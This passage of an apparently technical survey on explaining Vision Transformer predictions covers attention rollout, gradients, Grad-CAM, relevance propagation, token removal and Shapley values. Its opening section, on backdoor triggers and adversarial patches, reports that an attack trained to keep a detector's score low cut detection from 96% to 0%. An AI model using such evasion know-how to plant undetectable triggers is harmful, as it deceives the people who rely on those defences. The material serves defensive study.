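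Agreement between heads caught none of the faint triggers, which shows a clear limit of any defence that looks for one bright spot. Attackers can also adapt to the detector. When Huang and colleagues trained the BadVision attack to keep the second score low, detection fell from 96% to 0%. The attack's success also fell, from 99% to 35%, which they take as a sign that avoiding the detector ruins the attack. But an attack that works a third of the time and is never detected would still be a serious problem. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), which looks for triggers in a model's internal activations, also notes that earlier defences based on unusual attention maps work well only for local triggers, and that later attacks were designed to avoid them.

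### Patches placed in the scene

An attacker needs no access to the training data or the model's weights when using an adversarial patch. The attacker places a printed pattern near an object, and the camera records it with the rest of the scene. Checking the supply chain for tampering cannot reveal this weakness, because nobody has altered the model.

The softmax in self-attention can give a small area of an image a large influence. Suppose that, in one head of a ViT-B/16, the class token gives one patch a score of 6 and the other 196 tokens a score of 0. That patch covers about 0.5% of the image but gets a weight of exp(6) / (exp(6) + 196) = 0.67 in the head's weighted sum of value vectors. Whether this changes the predicted class still depends on the patch's value vector and on the other heads.

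The TrojViT attack in the table above changes the classification head but leaves the encoder as it was, so its pattern attracts attention in an untampered encoder, as an adversarial patch might. Checking agreement between attention heads still detected 90% of the images containing the pattern. This suggests that the same check could detect some adversarial patches, though the experiment inserted its patterns digitally. A printed patch also looks different as distance, angle and lighting change, so a defender needs to test the check on photographs of real scenes.

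One test for both kinds of pattern is to cover the most highlighted area and classify the image again. If the prediction changes, the covered area mattered, but it may have been the object itself. A person can usually tell whether it was by looking at the area. An automatic system can use a certified defence, which proves that no patch up to a given size can change the prediction.

The repairs also differ. Retraining on clean data can remove a planted trigger from the layers it affects, but an adversarial patch works on a model trained on clean data from the start. Adding images with patches to the training set may help against similar patches, but new ones may still fool the model.

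### What regulators ask for

Regulators address all three faults, though mostly in general terms. In draft guidance of January 2025 on medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to report performance for relevant subgroups of patients, which can expose a shortcut that the average hides. The guidance also lists manipulated training data and deliberately misleading inputs among the security risks to consider. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts are less firm about explanation. Their 2024 transparency principles call for clear information about a device's purpose, development and performance, but for information about its logic only "when available".

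The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for people who use a system in operation. The agency also asks developers for evidence that a trained model stays stable when its inputs vary, and mentions formal methods as one way to provide it.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Article 15 also calls for measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data, manipulated pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A downloaded ViT encoder that already contains a backdoor is a manipulated pretrained component. The Act leaves the choice of method to the developer and does not require attribution maps or formal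 proofs.

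## Scoring patches from attention, gradients and relevance

Covering the brightest spot of a heat map removes a trigger only if the map marks the patches that drove the prediction. Several methods use one or a few passes through the network to compute heat maps from attention weights, gradients of a logit, or shares of the logit passed back from layer to layer. Each of these leaves something out, and some methods cannot run on hierarchical models.

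### Attention in the last layer

The simplest map uses weights that the model has already computed. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, define the standard attention map as the class token's attention in the final layer, averaged over the heads. In ViT-B/16, the score of patch i is

score_i = (1/12) Σ_h a^h_{class,i}

where h numbers the 12 heads. A program drops the weight that the class token puts on itself, arranges the other 196 scores in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. This takes one forward pass.

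The formula does not depend on the class. The logits come from a linear layer after the last attention block, so replacing that layer with one trained for entirely different classes would leave the map unchanged. Models trained with DINO produce attention maps that outline the main objects with very little noise, even though their training uses no labels or classifier. A sharp outline of a dog is therefore no evidence that the dog led to the prediction "dog". The scores also refer to mixed tokens, and the map requires a class token.

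### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace mixed tokens back to the input. They developed it for language models, but it works the same way on patches. For each layer ℓ, rollout averages the attention tables of all heads into one table W_ℓ. It then mixes this table in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection:

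A_ℓ = 0.5 W_ℓ + 0.5 I

Finally, it multiplies the tables together, with the later layer on the left:

R_ℓ = A_ℓ R_{ℓ−1}, starting from R₀ = I

The map is the class token's row in the last R. Each entry is the sum of the weights of all routes from one input token to the final class token, where a route's weight is the product of the weights along it. Every row of R sums to one. *Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Kashefi, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes versions that take the minimum or maximum over the heads instead of the mean.

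A model with two layers, a class token and two patches, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. The table shows its layer 1 weights in the order class, A, B.

| Receiving token | Attention weights | Mixed with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| A | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In layer 2, the class token attends only to A, so its row is (0, 1, 0), or (0.5, 0.5, 0) after mixing. Rollout gives

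0.5 × (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) + 0.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.4) = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3)

Last-layer attention gives B a score of 0. Rollout gives B 0.3, because token A already contained information from B when the class token attended to A. It gives A 0.4 and the class token's starting state 0.3.

For the same attention weights, B's value depends heavily on the choice of an equal mix. Without the identity matrix, B would get 0.8 and be the most important patch. In the 36-layer ViT that Touvron and colleagues measured, a block's output averaged only about a fifth of the size of the input that bypassed it. A mix in that ratio would be one sixth attention and five sixths identity, and B would get 0.08, which would make it a minor patch.

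*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti et al., 2026) estimates from the data how to split relevance between the attention path and the skip path. The method multiplies gradients by activations at each layer's input and output, then divides relevance in proportion to the two totals. It also gives more weight to heads that strongly affect the class or concentrate on few tokens. But if a layer's output includes the residual input, as in a standard ViT, a layer that leaves its input unchanged would still send half of the relevance through the attention path.

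Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the largest flow from each input token to the class token. In the example, it gives the class token 0.5, A 0.7 and B 0.6. These values do not add up to one because the method calculates each flow separately. The computation for attention flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square, so attention flow is rarely practical for images.

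### What attention weights leave out

B's effect on the class score also depends on the value vector that carries its information, so neither zero nor 0.3 is enough to determine it. Suppose B's information does reach the class token with a weight of 0.3, as rollout estimates. If one unit of B's vector would raise the "dog" logit by 2 and lower the "cat" logit by 2, B adds 0.6 to "dog" and takes 0.6 from "cat". If the classifier ignores the direction of the vector, B changes neither logit, but rollout still gives it 0.3.

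*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) raises the same objection. Rollout returns one map per image regardless of the class, so in a photograph with a cat and a dog, it gives the same explanation for both predictions. It also cannot separate positive from negative contributions, so contributions that should cancel out add up instead.

Rollout also skips the MLPs, where a unit may respond only if information from A and B arrives together. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) lists ignoring nonlinear steps as one reason a token can get high attention without mattering for the class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the method more cautiously, to describe how attention spreads information rather than how the tokens change.

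Abnar and Zuidema had themselves warned about these simplifications. In their small language model, rollout's rank correlation with the effect of blanking out words was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for last-layer attention. On a sentiment classifier, where they used input gradients as the reference, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09.

### Input gradients

A gradient measures how much a logit reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. If F_c(x) is the logit of class c for image x, the simplest gradient map, known as saliency, is

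M(x) = |∂F_c(x)/∂x|

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and adding up the values within a patch gives a patch score. The gradient depends on the value vectors, the MLPs and the classifier, and it differs from class to class. It also reflects how tokens compete for attention. In the earlier example, patch 1 had the largest attention weight, 0.62, but added nothing to the "cat" logit. The derivative of that logit with respect to patch 1's attention score is 0.62 × (0 − 0.99) = −0.61, where 0.99 is the whole head's contribution. Slightly more attention to patch 1 would therefore lower the logit, which the attention weight does not show.

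However, gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes. Suppose a score equals min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ measure how clearly two patches show a cat's ears, and both are 1. Making one ear slightly less clear would not change the score, so both gradients are zero even though the ears are the only evidence. Researchers call this saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, still gives zero.

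Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image x′, often black, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of zero, both gradients in the ear example are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and zero after that. Each ear gets a score of 0.5, and the two add up to 1, the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for the baseline. In general, the scores add up to this difference, apart from errors in approximating the integral.

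The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels have x_i = x′_i, so a black cat's fur scores zero even if the model relies on it. With a grey baseline, the fur would get a score but grey pixels would score zero. A black image is also not an empty input for a ViT, because it still produces 196 tokens with position embeddings. Computing the integral takes many passes in practice, and Brocki and colleagues used 50.

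Noise is another difficulty. In deep networks, gradients can change abruptly between nearly identical images, which produces speckled maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the image with random noise added:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σ_n ∂F_c(x + noise_n)/∂x

VarGrad takes the variance of these gradients instead of their mean, so it loses their sign. Averaging removes some of the speckle, but the user has to choose the strength of the noise. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found in *AttnLRP* that neither SmoothGrad nor Integrated Gradients solved the problem for large Transformers.

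Gradient methods need only a derivative, so they run on any of the architectures described so far, but the quality of their maps can vary. Nishankar and colleagues point out in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that the limited exchange between Swin's windows can leave visible traces of the window borders in the map.

### Grad-CAM and the missing gradient

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels. In a CNN, let A^k be feature map k in that layer and Z the number of positions in it. Grad-CAM computes one weight per feature map and then adds up the weighted maps:

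α_k = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂F_c/∂A^k_{ij}

M_{ij} = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k_{ij})

For a CNN that averages its last feature maps and applies a linear layer, α_k is the class weight for map k divided by Z. Each position's score, before the ReLU sets negative values to zero, is therefore exactly what that position contributes to the logit, excluding the bias. The map is coarse, with 7 by 7 positions for a ResNet-50 at the usual image size.

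In a ViT-B/16, the 768 numbers in each patch token can take the place of the feature maps, arranged on the 14 by 14 grid. But a program that takes the patch tokens from the end of the last layer gets a blank map if the model reads only the class token. The logit is then

F_c = w_c · LN(z_class) + b_c

where z_class is the class token after layer 12. The last attention block updates this token with information from the patch tokens that enter the block. It updates the patch tokens at the same time, too late for the new versions to reach the class token. Their derivatives ∂F_c/∂z_i are therefore zero for every patch i, and so is every α_k. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, cut off the last block for the same reason when they collect patch features from a ViT-B/16.

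Chefer and colleagues got the best results from Grad-CAM on ViTs when they used the class token's attention weights in the last layer as the feature maps. Another option is to use the normalized patch tokens that enter the last attention block, the last point where they can still affect the class. However, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions. This loses nothing in a CNN with average pooling, where the gradient is the same everywhere, but it loses information in a ViT, where the class token depends much more on some patches than on others.

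Brocki and colleagues keep the gradients of the patches separate. If T_ik is number k in the normalized token of patch i before the last attention block, their score is

S_i = Σ_k T_ik ∂F_c/∂T_ik

A negative score counts as evidence against the class. The score would be the token's exact contribution if the logit were a linear function of the tokens, but attention and the MLP make it nonlinear. The score also covers only the last block and the classifier. If a high-norm token on an empty background stores information about the whole image, the background patch can get a high score that its own pixels do not justify.

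Grad-CAM runs without changes on a ViT that averages its final patch tokens, because every token receives a gradient. However, its scores refer to tokens in which attention has already mixed information from different patches.

### Gradient-weighted relevance

Chefer and colleagues wanted to follow the evidence back to the first layer, as rollout does, while distinguishing between classes. Their method has four steps:

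1. Give the target class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0. Pass this relevance back through the network, dividing it at each linear layer among the inputs that made a positive contribution.
2. In every attention block, save the relevance R of each attention weight and the gradient ∇A of the class score with respect to that weight.
3. Multiply R by ∇A entry by entry, set negative products to zero, average over the heads, and add the identity matrix.
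4. Multiply the tables from all blocks together as in rollout, and take the class token's row as the map.

The table for one block is

Ā = I + mean_h (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. In the example with patches A and B, rollout gave B the same 0.3 for every class. Here, B can get a high score for "dog" and none for "cat" if more attention to it would raise only the "dog" score.

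Step 1 needs care at residual connections, where large values can cancel out. Suppose the two paths contribute 1,000 and −999, so their sum is 1. Splitting a relevance of 1 in proportion to these contributions would give the paths 1,000 and −999, which still add up to 1 but would overwhelm the other relevance scores. Chefer and colleagues instead split the relevance in proportion to the contributions' absolute values. Each path then gets about 0.5, which is stable but counts the negative contribution as support.

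The result is specific to a class, but it has no fixed unit. Step 1 preserves the total relevance, but later steps change it by multiplying by gradients, removing negative values and adding an identity matrix. Achtibat and colleagues also object that the method cannot show evidence against a class. The method needs a square attention table and a class token, so it cannot be applied directly to Swin or EfficientViT.

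Tracing relevance through all the blocks contributes less than the design suggests. When Chefer and colleagues used only the last block, the maps' accuracy in outlining objects fell only from 79.7% to 78.3%. In a later version, they dropped step 1 and multiplied the gradients by the attention weights instead.

### Shares of the logit

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the scores a unit. It starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs of each layer, from the last layer to the first, so that the total stays the same:

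Σ_j R_j = F_c(x) in every layer

This property is called conservation. If it holds all the way down to the patches and the logit is 10, a patch with a score of 2 accounts for 2 of the 10.

At a linear layer, input i has the value x_i and contributes w_ji x_i to output z_j. The basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (w_ji x_i / (z_j + ε)) R_j

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 5 and −2 to an output of 3, and the output's relevance is also 3, the inputs get relevances of 5 and −2. In ViTs this rule produces noisy maps, so Achtibat and colleagues use a variant that multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ. With γ = 0.25 and positive inputs, the contributions become 6.25 and −2, and the relevances become 4.41 and −1.41. Both pairs of relevances add up to 3, so conservation does not determine which is right.

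Attention needs further rules, since it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image and applies a softmax. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, handles them as follows:

- A product, such as an attention weight times a value, gives half of its relevance to each factor.
- The softmax turns attention scores s_i into weights a_i. If the weights have relevance R_{a,i}, score i gets s_i (R_{a,i} − a_i Σ_j R_{a,j}).
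- GELU and layer normalization pass relevance on unchanged.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives that the softmax rule is the same as multiplying each score by its gradient. The rule does not preserve total relevance, because the softmax returns equal weights even when all scores are zero, and those weights cannot be attributed to any token. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a bias term that belongs to no patch.

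An older alternative, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. The next table shows the results of both methods on the earlier example with patches 1 and 2, in which the head added 0.99 to the "cat" logit. The last column shows how much higher the logit is with the patch than without it.

| Source | Attention weight | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Effect of presence |
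|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.07 | – |
| Patch 1 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.33 | −1.62 |
| Patch 2 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.99 | 0.28 | – |

Patch 1's value adds nothing to the logit, so CP-LRP gives the patch a relevance of zero. In AttnLRP, the weights have a total relevance of 0.496, half of 0.99, and patch 1's attention score has a relevance of 2.12 × (0 − 0.62 × 0.496) = −0.65. Half of this goes to the key of patch 1 and half to the query of the class token. The negative relevance reflects that patch 1 works against "cat", but AttnLRP's scores add up to 0.28 instead of 0.99.

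A real model may not behave like this example. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares CP-LRP and AttnLRP with the effect of removing words from the input of BERT, a language model. CP-LRP agreed better with the removals, although AttnLRP had done better in tests that delete or insert many features in order of importance. Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. The paper suggests that the softmax rule fails there because it relies on the slope at the current scores. If several scores are large and similar, that slope poorly predicts the effect of removing one token.

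They also proved that the equal split makes the scores depend on how a programmer groups a calculation. For example, in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the three factors scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one factor to zero would remove the whole 24. Linear attention allows this kind of regrouping, which EfficientViT uses to save computation. You and colleagues trained small linear-attention models on handwritten digits and found that the two groupings produced different scores for the same function.

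### How conservation fails without warning

AttnLRP's published rules cover a plain ViT, but not the patch merging, shifted windows or reduced keys of hierarchical models. Where a rule is missing, a program can fall back on the ordinary gradient multiplied by the input. For a normalization this makes the total exactly zero. Doubling all the inputs of a normalization leaves its output the same, so f(λa) = f(a) for any positive λ. Taking the derivative with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

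Σ_j a_j ∂f/∂a_j = 0

and the left side is the sum of the scores. For instance, f = a₁/(a₁ + a₂) equals 0.75 when a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. The gradients times the inputs are 0.19 and −0.19, which cancel out. If we treat the denominator as the constant 4, the scores are 0.75 and 0, and their sum matches the output.

Nishankar and colleagues, who developed HiLRP, measured how much of the logit the input scores account for in five models with hierarchical or linear-attention designs. A value of 1 would mean that the scores add up to the logit.

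| Model | AttnLRP without added rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Looking at the maps would not reveal the failure. The brightest pixel of the AttnLRP maps was still on the object in 80% to 98% of the images, because scores that add up to zero still have a maximum. A developer can detect the problem by dividing the sum of the scores by the logit, ideally after every stage of the network.

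### One rule for each type of operation

HiLRP assigns one rule to each of the four types of operation that make up these models.

| Operation | Example | What happens to the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Merging patches | Divided in proportion to the contributions |
| Product of two image-dependent quantities | Attention weights times values | Sent entirely to the values, as in CP-LRP |
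| Normalization or gate | Softmax, layer normalization | Passed on with the denominator held constant |
| Rearrangement | Shifting a window | Copied to the original position |

If every rule preserves the total, so does any sequence of them. Covering a new model then mostly means labelling its modules with the right type. Merging shows how one of the rules works. If a_p is an entry of the four joined tokens, o numbers the entries of the merged token, and w⁺ is a weight with negative values set to zero, then

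R_p = Σ_o (a_p w⁺_op / (Σ_q a_q w⁺_oq + ε)) R_o

The rule thus passes the relevance of each number in the merged token back to the entries that contributed to it, and each entry belongs to a known patch. The rule also covers the reduced keys of PVT, which come from larger blocks. Where blocks overlap, a token's relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them. In practice, HiLRP uses the milder version with γ = 0.25, which lets negative weights keep some influence.

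Shortly before HiLRP, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposed writing rules for operations instead of whole modules, since new modules keep appearing but combine the same basic operations. HiLRP adds the common treatment of merging and reduction. It also adds a check that stops the program with an error if a variant of layer normalization runs without its rule, because some software libraries contain variants that are easy to miss.

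Nishankar and colleagues chose CP-LRP for attention because it kept 0.82 of the relevance in their tests, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule. But the softmax rule located objects better on ViT-B, even though it more than doubled the error in the total. CP-LRP also does not account for the competition for attention that gave patch 1 its negative effect in the example.

Conservation holds for the tokens, but the γ rule changes the total relevance in the patch embedding and in early convolutions. For EfficientViT-B1, only 13% of the logit remains at the pixels. In every model, the choice of γ also changes which regions look important, and theory does not determine its value. On EfficientViT-B2, γ even affects the total at the tokens, which grows sharply as γ approaches zero and is still somewhat too large at the default setting.

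MobileViT-v2 does not fit the four types because one of its normalizations uses the entire image. Nishankar and colleagues tried holding the mean constant in that normalization, but this made the maps worse without improving conservation. Models that mix tokens through a step-by-step recurrence instead of attention would need a fifth rule.

Even perfect conservation would not prove that a map is faithful, because a method that assigned the whole logit to the top left patch of every image, regardless of which patches mattered, would conserve it exactly. A sum far from the logit is still a reason to reject a map as a breakdown of the prediction.

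### Models whose patch contributions add up

The Hindered Transformer (HiT) of Jeanneret and colleagues avoids rules for dividing relevance between patches as far as possible. With c_ℓ for the class token and X_ℓ for the patch tokens in layer ℓ, and leaving out normalization, its layers compute

- c_{ℓ+1} = c_ℓ + MHA(c_ℓ, X_ℓ)
- X_{ℓ+1} = X_ℓ + MLP(X_ℓ)

MHA is attention with the class token as the only query, so the patch tokens never mix. The final class token is the sum

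c_L = c₀ + Σ_ℓ (b_ℓ + Σ_i v_{ℓ,i})

where v_{ℓ,i} is what patch i adds in layer ℓ and b_ℓ is a bias. Applying the linear classifier to each term gives the patch scores, and their sum is the logit. HiT spreads the constants c₀ and b_ℓ evenly over the patches. The same sum can be arranged by layer, which shows that the last layers contribute most.

Some ambiguity remains in HiT-B, the Base version, because it averages 2-by-2 blocks of tokens between some layers. The map divides a block's score equally among its four tokens, even if only one of them contained something useful.

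The loss of accuracy can be larger than the six points on ImageNet. The table compares HiT-B with DeiT-B on ImageNet and on five datasets with more specific classes, for which Jeanneret and colleagues fine-tuned the models.

| Dataset | HiT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| Bird species | 79.0% | 84.9% |
| Dog breeds | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Car models | 86.2% | 93.0% |
| Aircraft types | 79.8% | 84.9% |
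| Pet breeds | 88.6% | 95.1% |

HiT-B makes twice as many errors on dog breeds and more than twice as many on pet breeds. The small version loses even more accuracy on ImageNet, reaching 71.4% compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S. Much of this loss occurs because patches don't exchange information. When the researchers replaced the averaging in another small version with 3 by 3 convolutions, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the convolutions mix neighbouring patches and make the scores harder to assign.

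B-cos networks take a related approach. For any one image, the whole network is equivalent to a single linear map, and multiplying this map by the input gives the contributions. The Transformer version, which begins with convolutional layers, reached 74.4% accuracy on ImageNet, close to HiT-B.

Another option is to leave the accurate model unchanged and approximate its decisions with a sum of points. This keeps the ViT's accuracy, but the explanation is no longer exact. AtomEx learns recurring parts, such as wheels or roof signs, from the tokens of a frozen ViT and awards points for each part that covers enough of the image. If the total reaches a threshold, the scorecard accepts the class. Across 20 ImageNet classes, the scorecards agreed with the ViT in 98.4% of cases, with accepted and rejected images weighted equally. However, most of the rejected images were easy. When Tredowicz and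 colleagues tested two classes against the five most similar classes, agreement fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses.

HiT's scores are exact for the prediction it made, but they do not predict how removing a patch would change its output. Its attention weights come from a softmax, so removing one patch raises the weights of the others, and the changed class token then produces different queries in later layers. Removing a patch with a score of zero can therefore still change the logit.

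## Testing a patch by removing it or replacing its activations

Attention maps, gradients and relevance scores all come from a run on the intact image, so they can only suggest what would happen if a patch were missing. An intervention measures it. It changes something, runs the model again and compares the scores. For patch i and predicted class c, the effect of removal is

effect_i = f_c(x) − f_c(x without i)

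Removing a patch or replacing its activations gives direct evidence of what the output depends on, if the change takes away the patch's information and does nothing else. This is difficult to achieve with images.

### What a model can run without

A CNN's filters need a value at every position, so a patch can only be replaced by a filler such as black, the average colour, noise or a blur. The network can respond to any filler.

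A plain ViT can run on fewer tokens. The program splits the image into patches and adds the position embeddings as usual, then deletes the tokens of the unwanted patches before the first layer. Setting the attention scores for those tokens to a very large negative number in every layer has the same effect, because the softmax then gives them almost no weight.

*LibraGrad* (2024) lists reasons to delete a patch's token rather than paint the patch black. If the image is a black drawing on white paper, black paint leaves most of the drawing's information in place. A blackened patch also keeps its token, which the model may use as working space, as it does with high-norm tokens. However, Swin's windows and merging steps require a complete grid, so its tokens cannot simply be deleted.

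### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how much fillers distort predictions. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet validation images, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 (26 million weights) and dropping the tokens for a ViT-S (22 million). They trained both models with only random crops and flips as augmentation, so the ViT was not trained on images with erased areas, unlike the DeiT models that Naseer and colleagues tested.

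With half of each image black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It was apparently classifying the pattern of squares. With only a quarter of the image black, most of its new predictions already had little relation to the original ones. Its predictions changed quickly even when the group removed the least salient patches first. The ViT's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when one changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

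Jain and colleagues call the distortion missingness bias. Average-colour and random-colour fillers produced similar results in the ResNet. Blurring reduced the bias but did not fully remove the information, because people could still roughly recognize many of the blurred images.

The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a widely used method, hides random combinations of image regions (1,000 in this experiment) and fits a linear model that predicts the logit based on which regions are visible. Its weights are the regions' scores. When the group repeated this with eight filler colours, the ResNet's top-scoring patches agreed across colours hardly more than randomly selected patches would. The ViT's scores did not change, but only because its patches were hidden by dropping tokens, which requires no filler colour.

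The main comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, so Jain and colleagues also tested the ViT with patches blacked out. The ViT still showed much less bias than the ResNet, so some of its advantage does not come from dropping tokens. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Retraining the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out also reduced its bias considerably, but an explanation of the retrained network may not apply to the original.

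Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) have since developed a closer equivalent of token dropping for CNNs. Their method, described in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, applies the mask to the feature maps inside the network so that the network processes only the visible part of the image, which greatly reduces the bias. They also warn that the shape of a mask can reveal the class, since cutting out a giraffe along its outline leaves a giraffe-shaped hole.

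### Why dropping tokens is not neutral

Several debugging methods assume that dropping a token removes all of its effect on the prediction. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (Kang et al., 2025) relies on this assumption to look for shortcuts, discarding influential tokens one at a time until a ViT no longer detects a polyp. In one example, the predicted probability of a polyp had fallen to 0.44 by that point.

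But a partial image is still an unusual input. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, hid random patches from ViT-Base classifiers and compared the predicted probabilities with those for the full image. With less than a quarter of the patches hidden, most removal methods changed the probabilities only a little. With more hidden, the predictions differed more from the originals under every method that involved no extra training, including masked attention.

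Covert and colleagues then fine-tuned each classifier to reproduce its original full-image predictions while a random number of patches was hidden. Afterwards, masked attention and blank patches worked about equally well, so training on incomplete images mattered more than the choice between them. This contradicts Jain and colleagues' conclusion that ViTs do not need retraining, at least when much of the image is missing. Fine-tuning also brings back the problem of explaining a model other than the original.

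A medical example shows what can go wrong. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), a ViT-B/16 correctly found a brain tumour in a scan but answered "healthy" after irrelevant areas were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible. To measure such a tendency, the paper compares how often the model predicts each class with and without missing patches:

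bias = Σ_c p′_c ln(p′_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of intact images assigned to class c, and p′_c is the share after removal. If a model finds tumours in half of the intact scans but in only 20% of the scans with patches removed, the bias is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.19. The measure misses errors that cancel out, because the result is zero if as many scans switch from "tumour" to "healthy" as the other way.

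Sridhar and colleagues correct the logits z of incomplete images with a linear formula, Wz + b, fitted so that the predictions match those for the intact images. Across their medical tasks, this often left less bias than masked attention did, so masking had not removed all of the bias. However, the images used for fitting include some whose removed patches contained the tumour, so the correction may hide part of the real effect of removing them.

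In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) removed about 90% of the patch tokens at four depths in eight pretrained ViTs with linear classifiers. For each image and depth, they ran 1,000 random selections and scored each token by how much higher the predicted class's probability was, on average, when the token was kept than when it was removed. In seven models, the tokens ranked similarly at all depths, with average rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.91. In SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on captioned images, the correlation was only 0.28.

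The exception has no class token or registers, so its high-norm tokens form on ordinary patches, where random removal can delete them. Keeping just the five highest-norm tokens reduced the measured importance of areas outside the object's box by up to 62%. Conversely, DINOv3's predictions collapsed when Wyatt and colleagues removed its class token and registers. A removal test deep inside a network can therefore wrongly attribute the damage to background pixels. Dropping tokens before the first layer avoids this error because the tokens have not yet exchanged information.

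### Two patches with the same evidence

The oldest removal test is occlusion, which hides one region at a time and records how far the score falls. For a ViT with 196 patches, hiding each patch in turn takes 197 runs of the model, including one on the intact image. Occlusion's main weakness would remain even if hiding a region introduced no artifacts.

Suppose a model recognizes a cat from either of two patches, A and B, which show its two ears.

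| Visible patches | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| Only A | 0.85 |
| Only B | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Hiding either patch A or patch B alone lowers the score by 0.05, but hiding both lowers it by 0.80. Testing one patch at a time would therefore underestimate how much the ears matter, because the ear that stays visible makes up for the hidden one. This redundancy is common in ViTs, which often keep their prediction with half of the image missing.

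Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the patches in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the score when it is added. Patch A raises the score by 0.75 if it is added first, from 0.10 to 0.85, but by only 0.05 if it is added second. Its average is therefore 0.40, and B's is the same. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the score with both patches and the score with neither.

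For d patches, let v(S) be the score when only the patches in set S are visible. The Shapley value of patch i is

φ_i = (1/d) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S of patches that exclude i, |S| is the number of patches in S, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. Dividing by C(d−1, |S|) gives every set size the same total weight.

A Shapley value still does not show whether evidence is redundant. Suppose instead that the model needs both ears, so that the score is 0.90 with both and 0.10 with one or none. A then adds nothing if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, so its average contribution is again 0.40. Hiding one ear would leave the score almost unchanged in the first model but lower it to 0.10 in the second. A developer has to look at the scores for the individual combinations to tell the two models apart.

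### Sampling combinations

With 196 patches there are 2¹⁹⁶ combinations, or about 10⁵⁹, so computing exact Shapley values is infeasible. KernelSHAP, which estimates them from a sample of combinations, needed more than 100,000 model runs per image in Covert and colleagues' tests. They trained a second ViT, the explainer, to predict the values for all patches in a single pass. For a given combination of visible patches, the training loss penalizes the difference between the sum of their predicted values and the classifier's score, so training does not require correct Shapley values as examples. Covert and colleagues proved that a training loss close to its minimum guarantees a small average error. By their estimate, the explainer was as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 runs. The approach requires fine-tuning the classifier on incomplete images and then training the explainer.

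A simpler use of random combinations comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Their method darkens random parts of the image and gives each pixel λ the score

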